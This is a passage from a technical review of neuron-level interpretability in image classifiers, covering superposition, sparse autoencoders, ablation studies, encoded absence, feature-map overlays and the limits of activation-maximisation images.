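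On this reading, 18 of the 32 confirmed neurons responded to more than half of the images of other concepts. Many of these responses were weak, and a high threshold would remove some of them. Still, a "fence" neuron that is active for 78 per cent of images without that label does not meet the standard of one pattern per neuron. The neurons also do not all have separate concepts, since six of them share the label "snowy mountain".

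### Why a neuron might mix patterns

A polysemantic neuron responds to several patterns that people see as unrelated. Barez and colleagues add the condition that changing the neuron's value must affect the network's behaviour for more than one of these patterns. Mu and Andreas's inspection didn't test this, so some of their 40 polysemantic neurons may have had secondary responses that don't affect the network's behaviour.

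The main explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A small example shows how it works. Suppose a layer has two units without a ReLU and has to store three patterns, A, B and C. It can represent them by three directions at 120 degrees to each other:

$$A = (1,\ 0), \qquad B = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad C = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

When several patterns are present, the layer adds up their directions. To read out a pattern, the next layer takes the dot product of the two units' values and that pattern's direction, then applies a ReLU.

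| Patterns present | Values of the two units | Readout of A, B, C before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A pattern that appears alone comes out exactly, because the ReLU removes the negative values it causes in the other two readouts. When two patterns appear together, each comes out at half strength, and when all three do, they cancel out completely. Neither unit has a simple meaning. The first is positive for A and negative for B and C, while the second distinguishes B from C.

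Whether this arrangement pays off depends on how often the patterns occur together. Suppose each one is present with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the error is the sum of the squared differences between the true values and the readouts. The average error is then

$$1.5\,p^2(1-p) + 3p^3 .$$

The alternative is to give A and B a unit each and always guess $p$ for C, which has an average error of $p(1-p)$. Superposition has the lower error if $p$ is below one third. At $p$ = 0.1, its error is 0.017, compared with 0.09 for the alternative. Most patterns in photographs are rare (few places in an image show a dog's ear or a lamp), so superposition would often be worthwhile.

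The networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* learned similar arrangements by themselves. With two units and five patterns that were always present, they stored the two most important patterns and dropped the rest. When each pattern was absent 80 per cent of the time, they stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, they stored all five, with the directions arranged in a pentagon.

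A layer with one pattern per neuron therefore needs at least as many neurons as patterns. This may be practical for handwritten digits, and Pan and Zhang's network for coloured digits had five neurons for five expected patterns. Without superposition, a network for photographs might have to become much larger or lose many of its rarer patterns. A layer with $n$ neurons has room for only $n$ directions at right angles, but the number of directions nearly at right angles grows exponentially with $n$.

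Adding neurons isn't enough, however. When Bau and colleagues tripled the last convolutional layer of a modified AlexNet from 256 to 768 neurons, many more concepts had a detector, but widening it further to 1,024 and 2,048 neurons didn't significantly increase that number. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which polysemantic neurons formed even though the network had enough neurons for all the patterns. They point out that polysemantic neurons don't prove that a network uses superposition, which remains a hypothesis for large language models.

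### Directions and sparse features instead of neurons

If networks store patterns as directions across several neurons, a reader could look for those directions without changing the neurons. In the toy layer, −0.5 times the first unit plus 0.87 times the second gives 1 for B alone and a negative value for A or C alone. After a ReLU, this sum detects B well unless other patterns are also present.

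Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, compared neurons with directions in an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. To find the directions, they used K-means to group images with similar activations and took the centre of each group as a direction. They scored each neuron and direction by how similar the five images that excited it most looked, as measured by a program that agreed moderately well with human judgements for early layers. The 256 directions scored higher than the 256 neurons.

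This is compatible with the rotation experiment, because carefully chosen mixtures of neurons can be more readable than single neurons even though random mixtures are less readable. The comparison somewhat favours K-means, because images near the centre of a group are likely to resemble each other whether or not the network uses the corresponding direction.

Most current research on directions uses sparse autoencoders, like those with which Gorton and Lewis compared robust and ordinary networks. Such a program reconstructs a layer's values $h$ from a few directions:

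$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b_d, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

Each column of $W_d$ is a direction, and the matching number in $z$, called a sparse feature, measures how strongly that direction is present. The first term of the loss encourages accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most features at zero. As with Pan and Zhang's sparsity term, training could lower the second term without making anything sparser, in this case by shrinking the numbers in $z$ and lengthening the directions. Barez and colleagues explain that researchers usually prevent this by fixing the length of each direction at 1.

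Sparse autoencoders now work on image networks too. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports interpretable features in several kinds of network, including the image encoder DINOv2. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on a ResNet-18, allowing only 16 to be active at a time. Giving more weight to the ResNet dimensions that already had a consistent meaning made the sparse features more consistent. So a sparse autoencoder works better when the underlying network is fairly readable, which suggests that it can be combined with methods that make the network itself readable.

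Researchers usually name a sparse feature by looking at the images that activate it most. According to *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025), this can fail when a feature doesn't correspond to one place in the image. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) instead gives the image encoder a blank white image, switches on one feature inside the encoder and has a connected language model describe the image. Since the image is blank, the description can't come from another object that often appears alongside the pattern.

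Sparse features are a serious alternative to readable neurons, because they can be applied to accurate networks without retraining them. But they achieve less than Pan and Zhang wanted. They reconstruct a layer's output only approximately, so they leave out some of what the layer passes on. Barez and colleagues also describe features that never activate, duplicate features, and lists of features that change when the training starts from different random weights. Sometimes a general feature fails to respond where it should because a more specific one responds instead. A list of features for one layer also doesn't explain how the network computed them from the pixels.

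### Switching neurons off

Overlap scores and top images show what a neuron responds to, but not whether the network depends on it. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warn that a striking picture of the input that most activates a neuron encourages people to assume that the neuron is responsible for a well-defined part of the task, an assumption that ablation tests.

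Early results seemed to show that readable neurons were not especially important. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) switched off neurons one at a time and found that a neuron's class selectivity was a poor predictor of how much accuracy the network lost without it. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, more selective neurons were somewhat less important (rank correlation −0.43). Nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers, and there was none in later layers.

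*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) showed that switching off a single neuron can barely change a network's overall accuracy but greatly reduce its accuracy on particular classes. In an AlexNet that distinguishes 365 kinds of place, switching off a neuron for beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 per cent for youth hostels and 15 per cent for bedrooms. Switching off a neuron for waterfalls lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 per cent. More than half of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, when switched off individually, caused a drop of over 10 per cent in at least one class.

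Some of these drops would occur by chance, because Zhou and colleagues picked the worst-affected of 365 classes for each neuron, with only 200 test images per class. But chance can't easily explain why the affected classes fit the neuron's apparent pattern. The waterfall neuron also mattered for fountains and hot springs, and a wheel neuron mattered for classes in which wheels are important. This is good evidence that the network uses these neurons for roughly what their images suggest.

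Several neurons share the evidence for each class. Zhou and colleagues also switched off neurons in sequence, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. On average, removing five neurons lowered the class's accuracy by about 28 per cent and removing ten lowered it by more than 40 per cent, while removing random neurons made almost no difference. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, silencing whole groups of neurons selective for a category such as faces also caused predictable recognition errors. Recognition suffered more for images that had activated the group more strongly.

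Ablation is hard to interpret when several neurons detect the same pattern. If a digit classifier has three neurons for vertical lines, switching off any one of them may change nothing, although the network relies on vertical lines. Ablation also can't show whether a network trained differently could have managed without such neurons, because it removes a neuron from a network that learned to work with it.

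### Training for or against class selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, avoided this problem by changing selectivity during training, with the method they later used to study attacks. The loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{pred} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{pred}$ is the cross-entropy and $\mu_{SI}$ is the average class selectivity (from 0 to 1) of the layers before the output. A positive α rewards selectivity and a negative α penalises it. Here too, they trained 20 networks at each setting.

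The main experiment used a ResNet-18 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| α | Average selectivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.12 | No significant difference from α = 0 |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| 0 | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| 5 | Higher than at α = 0 | About 25% |

Moderately penalising selectivity improved accuracy by two percentage points, while rewarding it reduced accuracy even at the smallest setting tried. On CIFAR-10, cutting the average selectivity of a ResNet-20 to about a twentieth of its original value lowered accuracy by only about two points.

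The loss measures selectivity only in single neurons, so selectivity might have shifted into mixtures of neurons. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the mixture with the highest possible selectivity. Penalising selectivity in single neurons generally lowered this maximum too, but hardly at all in the last two convolutional layers. Mixtures near the output therefore still contained information about the class, even though single neurons showed little of it.

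These results are a strong argument against making every neuron respond to a single class, but they are less relevant to making every neuron respond to a single pattern. A neuron for a pattern that several classes share, such as the neuron for "red" in the coloured digits, can't be very selective for one class. For example, a perfect detector of horizontal strokes might respond with 1 to the digits 2, 4, 5 and 7 and with 0 to the other six. If we measure its selectivity for one of those four digits, its average response to the other nine is 3/9, so its selectivity is (1 − 0.33)/(1 + 0.33) = 0.5. A perfect detector for a rounded stroke that occurs in six digits has a selectivity of only 0.29.

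Conversely, a highly selective neuron can still mix several patterns, like a "stork" map that responds to heads, legs and grass. The selectivity measure also leaves out where in the image a neuron responds, even though the position of a horizontal stroke can help distinguish a 4 from a 7.

Studies of simpler patterns give more support to readable neurons. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Ukita, in which networks whose neurons preferred edges at particular angles tended to generalise better. Switching off the neurons with the strongest preference did more damage than switching off the others. Edges at particular angles are much closer to Pan and Zhang's strokes than whole classes are. Zhou and colleagues found that neurons that matched a labelled concept well were important for particular classes, but the link was weaker than for class selectivity, apparently because such neurons contribute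 to many classes at once.

*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that class selectivity is important for learning in the first few passes through the data. A finished network could therefore do well with little selectivity even if it needed more early in training.

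## What a feature map shows about a neuron and what it leaves out

Pan and Zhang's main evidence that their neurons are readable is a set of pictures in which each row shows one neuron's feature map as a coloured overlay on several digits. The overlay reliably shows where the neuron was active on those digits, and roughly how strongly, because a feature map, unlike many heatmaps, consists of the numbers that the next layer receives. Naming the neuron "vertical line" makes two further claims, that the name also fits the neuron's behaviour on images outside the row and that the line caused the response.

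### The choice of images and neurons

A short row of images can miss a second pattern. Suppose a neuron for vertical lines also responds to dots, and dots account for 5 per cent of the images that activate it. The probability that ten of those images, picked at random, include no dots is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6. It takes 59 images to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one with dots. If the row shows only the images with the strongest responses, and dots excite the neuron weakly, even a long row may not include them. The row also needs images without vertical lines, because a neuron that responds to any stroke would seem to detect vertical lines if the row showed only 1s.

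Pan and Zhang selected the six MNIST neurons they describe. A random choice would have been much better evidence, because if only half of the 30 neurons were readable, six random ones would all be readable less than 1 per cent of the time.

### Patterns that always occur together

Even a complete set of feature maps can't distinguish between two descriptions that agree on every image in the dataset. In a constructed example, two colour filters each multiply a pixel's red, green and blue values by three weights and apply a ReLU. The first filter has the weights (1, 0, 0) and the second has (1, −1, −1).

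| Colour of the stroke | Red, green, blue | Filter (1, 0, 0) | Filter (1, −1, −1) before ReLU | Filter (1, −1, −1) after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Green | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Blue | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Yellow | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| White | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The first filter responds to red, and the second responds to red only when green and blue are both absent. They produce identical maps on red, green and blue strokes, but on yellow and white strokes the first gives 1 and the second gives 0. Pan and Zhang's coloured digits are all pure red, green or blue, so maps from that dataset cannot show which description fits their "red" neuron.

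Every filter with the weights (1, −*a*, −*b*) gives the same maps on these digits, as long as *a* and *b* are not negative. Training is unlikely to make both zero. If the green weight is positive, the neuron responds to green digits and the sparsity term pushes the weight down. Once the weight is negative, the ReLU outputs zero on green digits and blocks further correction, so the weight stays roughly where it is. The trained neuron is therefore more likely to be some version of "red and not green" than plain "red". Maps from before the ReLU would show this even on the original digits, because a green stroke would give a negative value instead of zero.

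Shapes cause the same difficulty. Suppose a neuron is active on every "1" in a row and inactive on horizontal bars. It could detect vertical lines, or it could detect the digit 1, meaning an upright stroke with empty space on both sides. Testing it on a slanted 1 and on the upright stroke of a 4 would help to show which, because the slanted 1 has no vertical line and the 4 has one but is a different digit. The digit description is more plausible when the neuron's value depends on a larger patch of the image. The 16-pixel patches in the second layer of the MNIST network have room for most of a digit, but the patches in the network for coloured digits are only 7 pixels wide, which is too small for a whole one.

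The hand-made filter for vertical lines, with −1, 2, −1 in each row, has a hidden condition of this kind. A stroke one pixel wide gives 6, but a stroke three pixels wide gives 3 along each side and 0 in the middle, because the outer pixels cancel the central one. "Thin vertical line with nothing beside it" is a more accurate name, but someone who saw only a row of thin strokes would have no reason to choose it.

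### Encoded absence

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, study such conditions systematically. They call a neuron's response to a missing pattern an encoded absence. Let $C$ be 1 if a concept is present in an image $x$ and 0 if it is not. Neuron $j$ encodes the absence of the concept in the context of $x$ if

$$f_j([x,\, C=1]) < f_j([x,\, C=0]),$$

so that adding the concept lowers the neuron's value. The second colour filter encodes the absence of green in a yellow stroke, and the first doesn't.

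A network can build such a neuron by combining a negative weight from a neuron that detects the concept with a source of positive values for it to suppress. That source can be another pattern, an average over the previous layer or the bias.

Hesse and colleagues' first demonstration copies a circuit from the fruit fly. Some of the fly's neurons respond to rightward motion only when there is no leftward motion, which helps the fly distinguish things moving past it from an approaching predator, whose outline expands in several directions at once. The researchers set the weights of a small network by hand to do the same with two consecutive video frames. One first-layer neuron detects rightward motion and another detects leftward motion. The first output subtracts leftward from rightward motion, and the second output averages them. The researchers then applied two standard tools to the first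 output, a heatmap for a clip that shows only rightward motion and a search for the image patch that excites the output most. Both tools showed rightward motion, but neither showed that leftward motion also affects the output.

In the second demonstration, the network learned its own weights for deciding whether an image contained a green pixel among 8 to 12 red, blue or purple ones. It learned to connect the "no green pixel" output to a neuron for red and blue with a positive weight, and to a neuron for green with a negative weight. The usual tools again highlighted only the red and blue pixels, which are equally common in both classes. This task almost forces the network to encode an absence, since one class is defined by the lack of a green pixel. More surprisingly, red and blue pixels also suppressed the "green pixel" output, although they don't help distinguish the classes.

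To see whether this happens in ordinary classifiers, Hesse and colleagues tested three networks trained on ImageNet. For each neuron in a late layer, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a patch of 48 by 48 pixels into a random corner. The patch was either random, one of those that activate the neuron most, or one of the eight that activate it least. The table shows the average activation. For the transformer, which cuts the image into small squares and mixes information between all of them, it shows the average of the lowest value in each image.

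| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Transformer (ViT-B/16) | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

Random patches changed the activation little, while the least activating patches reduced it by more than two-thirds in VGG19 and more than four-fifths in ResNet-50. The effect was statistically significant for all 512 neurons in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 in the transformer. In ResNet-50 it was strong in the first and last blocks of layers and weaker in between.

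These figures probably exaggerate how much a patch weakens the response to the original pattern. With 64-by-64-pixel patches, the average for VGG19 fell to −0.38, so the averages must include negative values from before the ReLU. A neuron could respond to a dog's snout as strongly as before while large negative values in the corner pull down the average for the whole image. In VGG19, the ReLU would then set those corner values to zero, and the next layer would receive the snout's response unchanged.

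Nearly every neuron also meets the definition, because nearly every neuron has some negative weights and therefore some pattern that lowers its value. It matters more whether this suppression affects the network's answers. Hesse and colleagues took images that ResNet-50 classified correctly, found the most important late neuron for each, and pasted that neuron's eight least activating patches along the image's border. This changed the answer in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent for random patches. But a patch showing another breed of dog can also change the answer by adding direct evidence for that breed. When the patches were allowed only to lower neurons' values, the answer changed in 8.2 per cent of cases, compared with 3.5 per cent for random patches. Suppression therefore affects the answers, but much less than the first comparison suggests.

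The suppressing patterns seem to help the network tell similar classes apart. One neuron that was important for recognising Border Collies responded least to patches showing Leonbergers, another dog breed. For each published example, the researchers chose three clear patches out of eight, and they acknowledge that the full sets look less uniform.

The same test helps clarify what NOT means in Mu and Andreas's formulas, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Patches showing the concept after NOT lowered activation no more than random patches did (2.51 against 2.53 in VGG19). NOT therefore generally means that the neuron's active region doesn't overlap with the concept, rather than that the concept suppresses the neuron.

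Hesse and colleagues propose two remedies to use alongside the usual tools. The first is to look at the images or patches that give a neuron its lowest value before the ReLU. The second is to draw the heatmap for a class on images of other classes, where the suppressing patterns are more likely to occur. For example, a heatmap for "Border Collie" on a photograph of a Leonberger can mark the Leonberger's features as evidence against the class, which a heatmap on a photograph of a Border Collie cannot do.

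They tried the second remedy on a classifier of skin lesions. In the training images, every benign lesion had a coloured plaster-like patch next to it and no malignant one did. A common correction penalises the network if the heatmap for the correct class covers the patch. Networks trained this way still recognised only 17 per cent of malignant lesions when the patch was next to malignant lesions instead, apparently because they used its absence as a sign of malignancy. Applying the same penalty to the heatmap for the other class as well raised the figure to 43 per cent. The patch still had a large effect, since the same network recognised 88 per cent of malignant lesions without one. The researchers nevertheless conclude that the added penalty removes the bias, because accuracy on images without patches matched that of a network trained on unbiased data.

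Both remedies have limits. Producing heatmaps for other classes roughly doubled the computation with two classes, and the computation grows with the number of classes. Heatmaps are also noisy, so a negative area doesn't prove that anything is suppressing the neuron. The definition assumes that one can add or remove a concept without changing anything else, but removing something from a photograph always means putting something else in its place.

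A neuron that encodes an absence can still be readable. Doctors reason from missing symptoms, and "red without green or blue" is easy to understand. But a user who approves the neuron as "red" will make wrong predictions about yellow digits.

### From a coarse grid back to the image

An overlay also depends on how its makers turn numbers into colours. On the short horizontal bar from the hand-made example, the vertical-line filter gives 1 at the tips, compared with 6 on a real stroke. The tips look faint if one colour scale covers all the images, but as bright as the stroke if each image has its own scale. They disappear if the overlay hides everything below 2. Pan and Zhang don't say which scale they used.

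Thresholds based on percentiles within each map can be especially misleading. Some methods draw a box around the top 10 per cent of values in each map, so a box appears even if the neuron barely responds to the image. Bau and colleagues avoided this by setting one threshold for each neuron across the whole collection of images, so a neuron could have no active region in an image.

Enlarging the map to cover the image also misrepresents which pixels each value depends on. The second layer of Pan and Zhang's MNIST network produces maps of 4 by 4 values if the filters stay within the edges of the image. Stretched over a digit of 28 by 28 pixels, each value fills a square 7 pixels wide, but it depends on a patch 16 pixels wide, with about five times the area. The top-left value covers pixels 1 to 7 in each direction but depends on pixels 1 to 16, so its square is centred 4.5 pixels too close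 to the top and left edges. The enlarged map also hides the overlap between patches, which share 12 of their 16 columns when their squares are horizontal neighbours.

In deeper networks, a single value in a feature map can depend on the entire image. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, measured how this affects explanations such as "this part of the image looks like that prototype". They compared two ways of choosing which part of the image to show the user. ProtoTree enlarges the position in a coarse map that is most similar to the prototype, while PRP traces the similarity score back through the network's layers to individual pixels.

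For a ProtoTree trained on birds, the researchers deleted the pixels that enlargement and PRP each marked as most important, up to 2 per cent of the image. Deleting the pixels marked by enlargement left an average of 98 per cent of the similarity, so those pixels had hardly mattered. Deleting those marked by PRP left 77 per cent. The enlarged maps also placed 35.4 per cent of the prototypes almost entirely on the background, while PRP placed only one there (0.5 per cent). A user who trusted the enlarged maps would have rejected many prototypes that depended on the bird. Schlinge and colleagues chose PRP for their own evaluation because enlargement assumes the network has preserved the positions of things in the image.

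Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested for dependence more directly. They drew the usual box around a prototype's strongest response to a photograph of a bird, then used a gradient attack on only the pixels outside the box to try to weaken the response. If the response depended only on the pixels in the box, the attack would have no effect.

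In ProtoPNet, which introduced such prototypes, the response fell by an average of 24 per cent and accuracy fell from 76.4 to 68.2 per cent. In TesNet, which measures similarity differently, the response fell by 3 per cent. Replacing ProtoPNet's ResNet-34 with VGG16, whose values depend on smaller parts of the image, reduced the drop in response from 24 to 7 per cent. The attack searched for the most damaging changes, so an ordinary change of background would probably have less effect.

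Covering random rectangles of the training images with grey or noise reduced ProtoPNet's drop from 24 to 5 per cent and slightly improved its accuracy. Adding a loss that compares the map for the whole image with the map for the boxed part alone reduced the drop to 2 per cent.

This problem is worse in transformers, because every layer mixes information from the whole image. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) examined transformers that output how much evidence each part of a bird or other object provides for the answer. When they painted over a part with the image's average colour, the evidence attributed to that part in existing networks was still 75 to 95 per cent of its original value. Most of the evidence attributed to a wing, for instance, must therefore have come from elsewhere.

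The researchers also made five such networks process each part without access to the rest of the image, and accuracy on birds fell by between 33 and 82 percentage points. The unfamiliar input could explain some of this loss, but retraining recovered only part of it. Their own network processes each part separately from the start. It allows parts to interact only in pairs, and lists these interactions as separate evidence. When a part was painted over, the network kept 3 per cent of that part's evidence. It was also more accurate on average than the networks it was compared with.

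A map's peak can therefore be in the right place for the wrong reason. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* reports that, for most of its prototypes, the highest value falls inside the box people drew around the concept. This is a useful check of where the network responds, but it doesn't show which pixels caused the response.

### Averages over many images

*Neural Ideals and Neural Codes* (Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla, 2026) makes a picture for each neuron from all the training images instead of a selected few. The network is fully connected, has hidden layers of 64 and 16 neurons, and was trained on MNIST. Each picture is the average of the images that activate the neuron minus the average of those that don't. Red marks pixels that are brighter on average when the neuron is active, and blue marks pixels that are brighter on average when it is inactive.

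This removes the bias of a hand-picked row, but it can't separate patterns that occur together. Suppose a neuron has a positive weight on one central pixel and zero on all the others. Many 1s, 3s and 8s would activate it, but most 0s would not. The difference would probably show a blurred stroke through the centre with a ring around it, so the neuron would seem to detect something much more complex than one pixel. Averaging also hides mixtures. If half of the activating images contain a loop at the top and the other half a line at the bottom, the picture shows both faintly, as if they were one pattern. The method also counts each neuron only as active or silent, so a weak response has the same influence as a strong one.

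Yerrapati and colleagues call the average of the silent images a "suppression feature". The term is too strong, because a neuron can be silent without anything suppressing it. Both colour filters in the constructed example are silent on green and blue digits, so their averages would be identical, but green suppresses only one of the filters.

### Whether later layers use the response

A feature map doesn't show how the next layer uses the neuron's output, so Yerrapati and colleagues also examine the weights from the last hidden layer to the ten digits. The digit 3 has a strong positive weight from one neuron and a negative weight from another, while 6 has some of the strongest negative weights. They conclude that the network recognises each digit by a combination of neurons that count for and against it.

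These weights show only part of a neuron's effect, because each is multiplied by the neuron's value. A weight of 2 on a neuron that rarely exceeds 0.1 usually adds no more than 0.2 to a score, while a weight of 0.5 on a neuron that reaches 3 adds 1.5. The most direct way to test a neuron's effect is ablation, which switches the neuron off. Removing a pattern from the image is less specific because it affects other neurons too, but it can test whether the evidence an explanation credits to each part of an image predicts the effect of removing that part. When Tomczyk and colleagues ran this test, the rank correlation was 0.94 for their network and no higher than 0.34 for the others, so the evidence displayed for those other networks was a poor guide to what their answers depended on.

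### Checks that could settle a claim

The quickest way to choose between rival descriptions of a neuron is to test it on images for which they predict different responses. For the "red" neuron, these could be yellow digits, which are easy to make, and the original MNIST digits, which are white. For a "vertical line" neuron, they could include slanted 1s, thick strokes, the upright of a 4 on its own and the sides of a square. If the training data contains no such images, they should come from elsewhere.

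Another check is to edit the pattern. If a neuron detects vertical strokes, erasing the stroke should remove its response, drawing one on a blank image should produce it, and changing the rest of the digit should not affect it. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* provides three ways to test the last condition: searching for the most damaging change outside the concept's region, switching to another image with the same concept label, or covering the region of a different concept. Many of the concept neurons in that study failed, even when the training data contained no misleading correlations. Edits are easier to interpret on digits than on photographs, because erasing a stroke leaves the same black background that surrounds every digit.

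In the first layer, a reader can also inspect the weights. Each neuron in the network for coloured digits has a bias and 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 weights, which fit into three small grids, one per colour. Green and blue weights close to zero would support the description "red", and clearly negative ones would support "red and neither green nor blue". The weights and bias determine the neuron's response to every possible image, whereas a set of test images shows its response only to those images. In the second layer of the MNIST network, each neuron has 250 weights, which apply to the first layer's maps instead of to pixels. A reader can interpret these weights only through the names of the first-layer neurons, so one wrong name would distort the description of every second-layer neuron that relies on it.

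## How far synthesised images reveal what a neuron computes

When a neuron's weights are too hard to read, another approach is to compute and examine an image that makes the neuron respond as strongly as possible. This is called feature visualisation or activation maximisation.

The computation uses the same kind of gradient as training, but it changes the pixels instead of the weights. It starts with random noise $x$ and works out how the neuron's response $s(x)$ would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Then it moves all the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the response, and repeats:

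$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial s(x)}{\partial x},$$

where η sets the size of the step. For a convolutional neuron, $s$ is usually the average of its feature map. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out that this finds only a local maximum, so another starting image can lead to a different result.

The hand-made filter for vertical lines, with −1, 2, −1 in each row, is a simple test case. The image that maximises the total of its feature map after the ReLU consists of black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, because this pattern fits in the most lines. The stripes correctly show that the filter prefers thin lines with dark pixels on both sides. But no handwritten digit looks like that, and someone who saw only the stripes might think the neuron detects a texture.

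### Why the images need priors

In larger networks, the plain method mostly produces noise. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) describe images full of fine patterns that excite the neuron strongly but look meaningless to people. They think these patterns are closely related to adversarial examples. Pooling and filters that move several pixels at a time probably contribute by creating checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

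Researchers therefore add priors, which are constraints that favour natural-looking images. A common version maximises

$$s(x) - \alpha \lVert x \rVert_2^2 - \beta\,\mathrm{TV}(x),$$

where the first penalty discourages large pixel values and TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Many researchers also shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive small changes can build up. *SALVE* (2025) combines both penalties with random transformations to visualise the sparse features of an autoencoder. A third option is to let an image generator trained on photographs produce the image. This gives the most realistic results, but Olah and colleagues warn that it may be unclear what came from the network and what from the generator.

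The simpler priors can also mislead. In the striped image, the TV penalty suppresses the neuron's own pattern along with noise, because thin lines consist of differences between neighbouring pixels. If $s$ is the total of the feature map, the stripes remain the best image for any β below 3, and a blank image is best above that.

The penalty on large values can hide which inputs a neuron ignores. For example, the two colour filters have the weights (1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, −1) for red, green and blue. If we maximise their values before the ReLU without a penalty, the second filter's image is pure red, but the first filter's image keeps the green and blue from the starting noise because they don't affect its value. A mild penalty removes this green and blue, so both images become pure red. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that different priors give significantly different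 images, and that people cherry-pick when they make them.

### Causes, correlates and several triggers

The main argument for synthesised images is that they can separate what causes a neuron's response from what accompanies it. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear in dogs' faces, so photographs alone may not show which of the two a neuron responds to. If only the eye matters, an optimised image can leave out the face. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, adds that a dataset may lack the most informative images, and that it is hard to summarise a neuron from a large set of photographs.

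An image can also show distinctions that are lost in a verbal description. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, found several neurons in one network that detect floppy ears, apparently of different lengths and degrees of droopiness. They chose priors that did not involve an image generator, so that the content of each image would be causally linked to the neuron's response, and they also looked at photographs that excited each neuron to different degrees. They thought it could be useful to think of a neuron as a detector even if it was not a flawless one.

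A single image can still miss some of what activates a neuron. In *Feature Visualization*, one neuron's image showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. The researchers then optimised several images together, using an objective that favoured differences between them. Some of these images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so the neuron seemed to respond mainly to the texture of fur. Photographs that activated the neuron broadly confirmed this, though one showed a spoon similar to fur in texture and colour. The same method revealed a polysemantic neuron that responds to cats, foxes and cars. But favouring differences can also add unrelated details, such as stray eyes, so researchers need to check the results against photographs.

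### How a network processes synthesised images

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether a synthesised image activates a network in the same way as the photographs it is supposed to explain. They used the output neurons of Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet), a mid-2010s classifier often used in this research. Each neuron stands for one class, so its correct meaning is known.

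In one study, researchers fed a synthesised image and a photograph of the same class through the network and used a rank correlation to compare the activations in each layer. They rescaled the results so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The synthesised images scored close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers, which means a synthesised image of a cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza would be. The similarity rose only in the last third.

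Some of this gap could arise because the method works as intended. Photographs of aeroplanes share a blue sky as well as wings, and an image that leaves out the sky loses that part of the similarity. But the wings should still produce a clear similarity in the middle layers, where many neurons respond to parts of objects. The test covers one method and the output neurons of one network, so synthesised images might be more informative for neurons that respond to simple strokes. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthesised images to form hypotheses about what a neuron does, but not to confirm them. They also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its synthesised images are misleading while its answers on ordinary photographs hardly change.

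### What a function's extremes reveal

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a more general limit. It concerns a user who has to predict a neuron's value $f(x)$ for a new image $x$, knowing exactly which images give the neuron its highest and lowest values and what those values are. Optimisation usually provides less information than this.

One option is to ignore the images and always guess the value halfway between the extremes. This guess is never wrong by more than

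$$\frac{f_{max} - f_{min}}{2}.$$

By the first theorem, no other way of using the same information can guarantee a smaller error if the user knows only that a neural network computes $f$. Knowing that $f$ consists of linear pieces, or that it is monotonic, doesn't help. By the second theorem, the user can't even be sure of telling whether $f(x)$ is closer to the highest or the lowest value.

Two functions on the interval from 0 to 1, each made of two straight lines, illustrate the problem:

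| $x$ | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

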